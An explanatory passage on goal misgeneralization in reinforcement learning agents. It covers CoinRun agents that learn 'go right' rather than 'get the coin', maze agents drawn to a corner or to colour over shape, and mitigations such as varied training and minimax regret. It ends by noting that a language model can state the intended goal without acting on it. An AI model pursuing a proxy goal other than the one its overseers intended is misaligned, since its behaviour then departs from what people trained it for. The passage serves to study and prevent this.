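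The success rate alone can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. In the experiments of *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got randomly placed coins in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. According to the paper, the difference may come only from better avoidance of monsters and lava. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. However, Langosco and colleagues reported that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have if it had been invisible.

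More varied training helped. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a replication by *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. But in a similar maze game, an agent trained to find cheese in the upper right corner kept heading for that corner until the region where the cheese could appear during training was quite large.

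Both goals produce the same actions in training, so any complexity measure computed from those actions gives both the same score, and we can't use that score to tell which goal the agent has. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines this situation as goal-environment ambiguity, and proves that training in such an environment may produce an agent with the wrong goal.

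Assuming instead that the agent has the simpler of the two goals requires knowing which is simpler for the network. In English, "get the coin" is about as short as "go right". For a network that takes pixels as input, going right may be simpler because it doesn't require recognizing a coin. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn such substitute goals when those goals rely on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback.

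Experiments with colored shapes show how hard such predictions are. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following color over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) also trained image-based agents in mazes, but found that shape generally mattered more than color.

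Brown and Young trained 108 agents to seek one object, or one object and then another, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. The choices were consistent enough that object scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others. The choices also depended on training history. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features that the second object lacked, and reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Two agents that do the same task equally well may therefore seek different objects in a new maze. Brown and Young predicted many of these preferences with a simple model of the full training sequence.

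Another approach is to train the agent in levels where the candidate goals conflict. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) assumes that such levels are available for training and that the reward in them is reliable, but it doesn't require anyone to know the false goal in advance. This approach again measures on the shifted inputs, and it cannot help if every level available before deployment fits both goals.

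*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that many examples of goal misgeneralization depend on very simple systems, and that none comes close to the severity needed for a catastrophe. It adds that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake in a game that rewards opening chests. (An agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on such a game made the milder mistake of routinely collecting all the keys before opening the remaining chests.) The objection is a good reason not to extrapolate from CoinRun to the likely goals of a language model. But a model can describe the intended goal correctly without acting on it, so finding out which goal it follows still requires a test in which the intended goal conflicts with the alternative.
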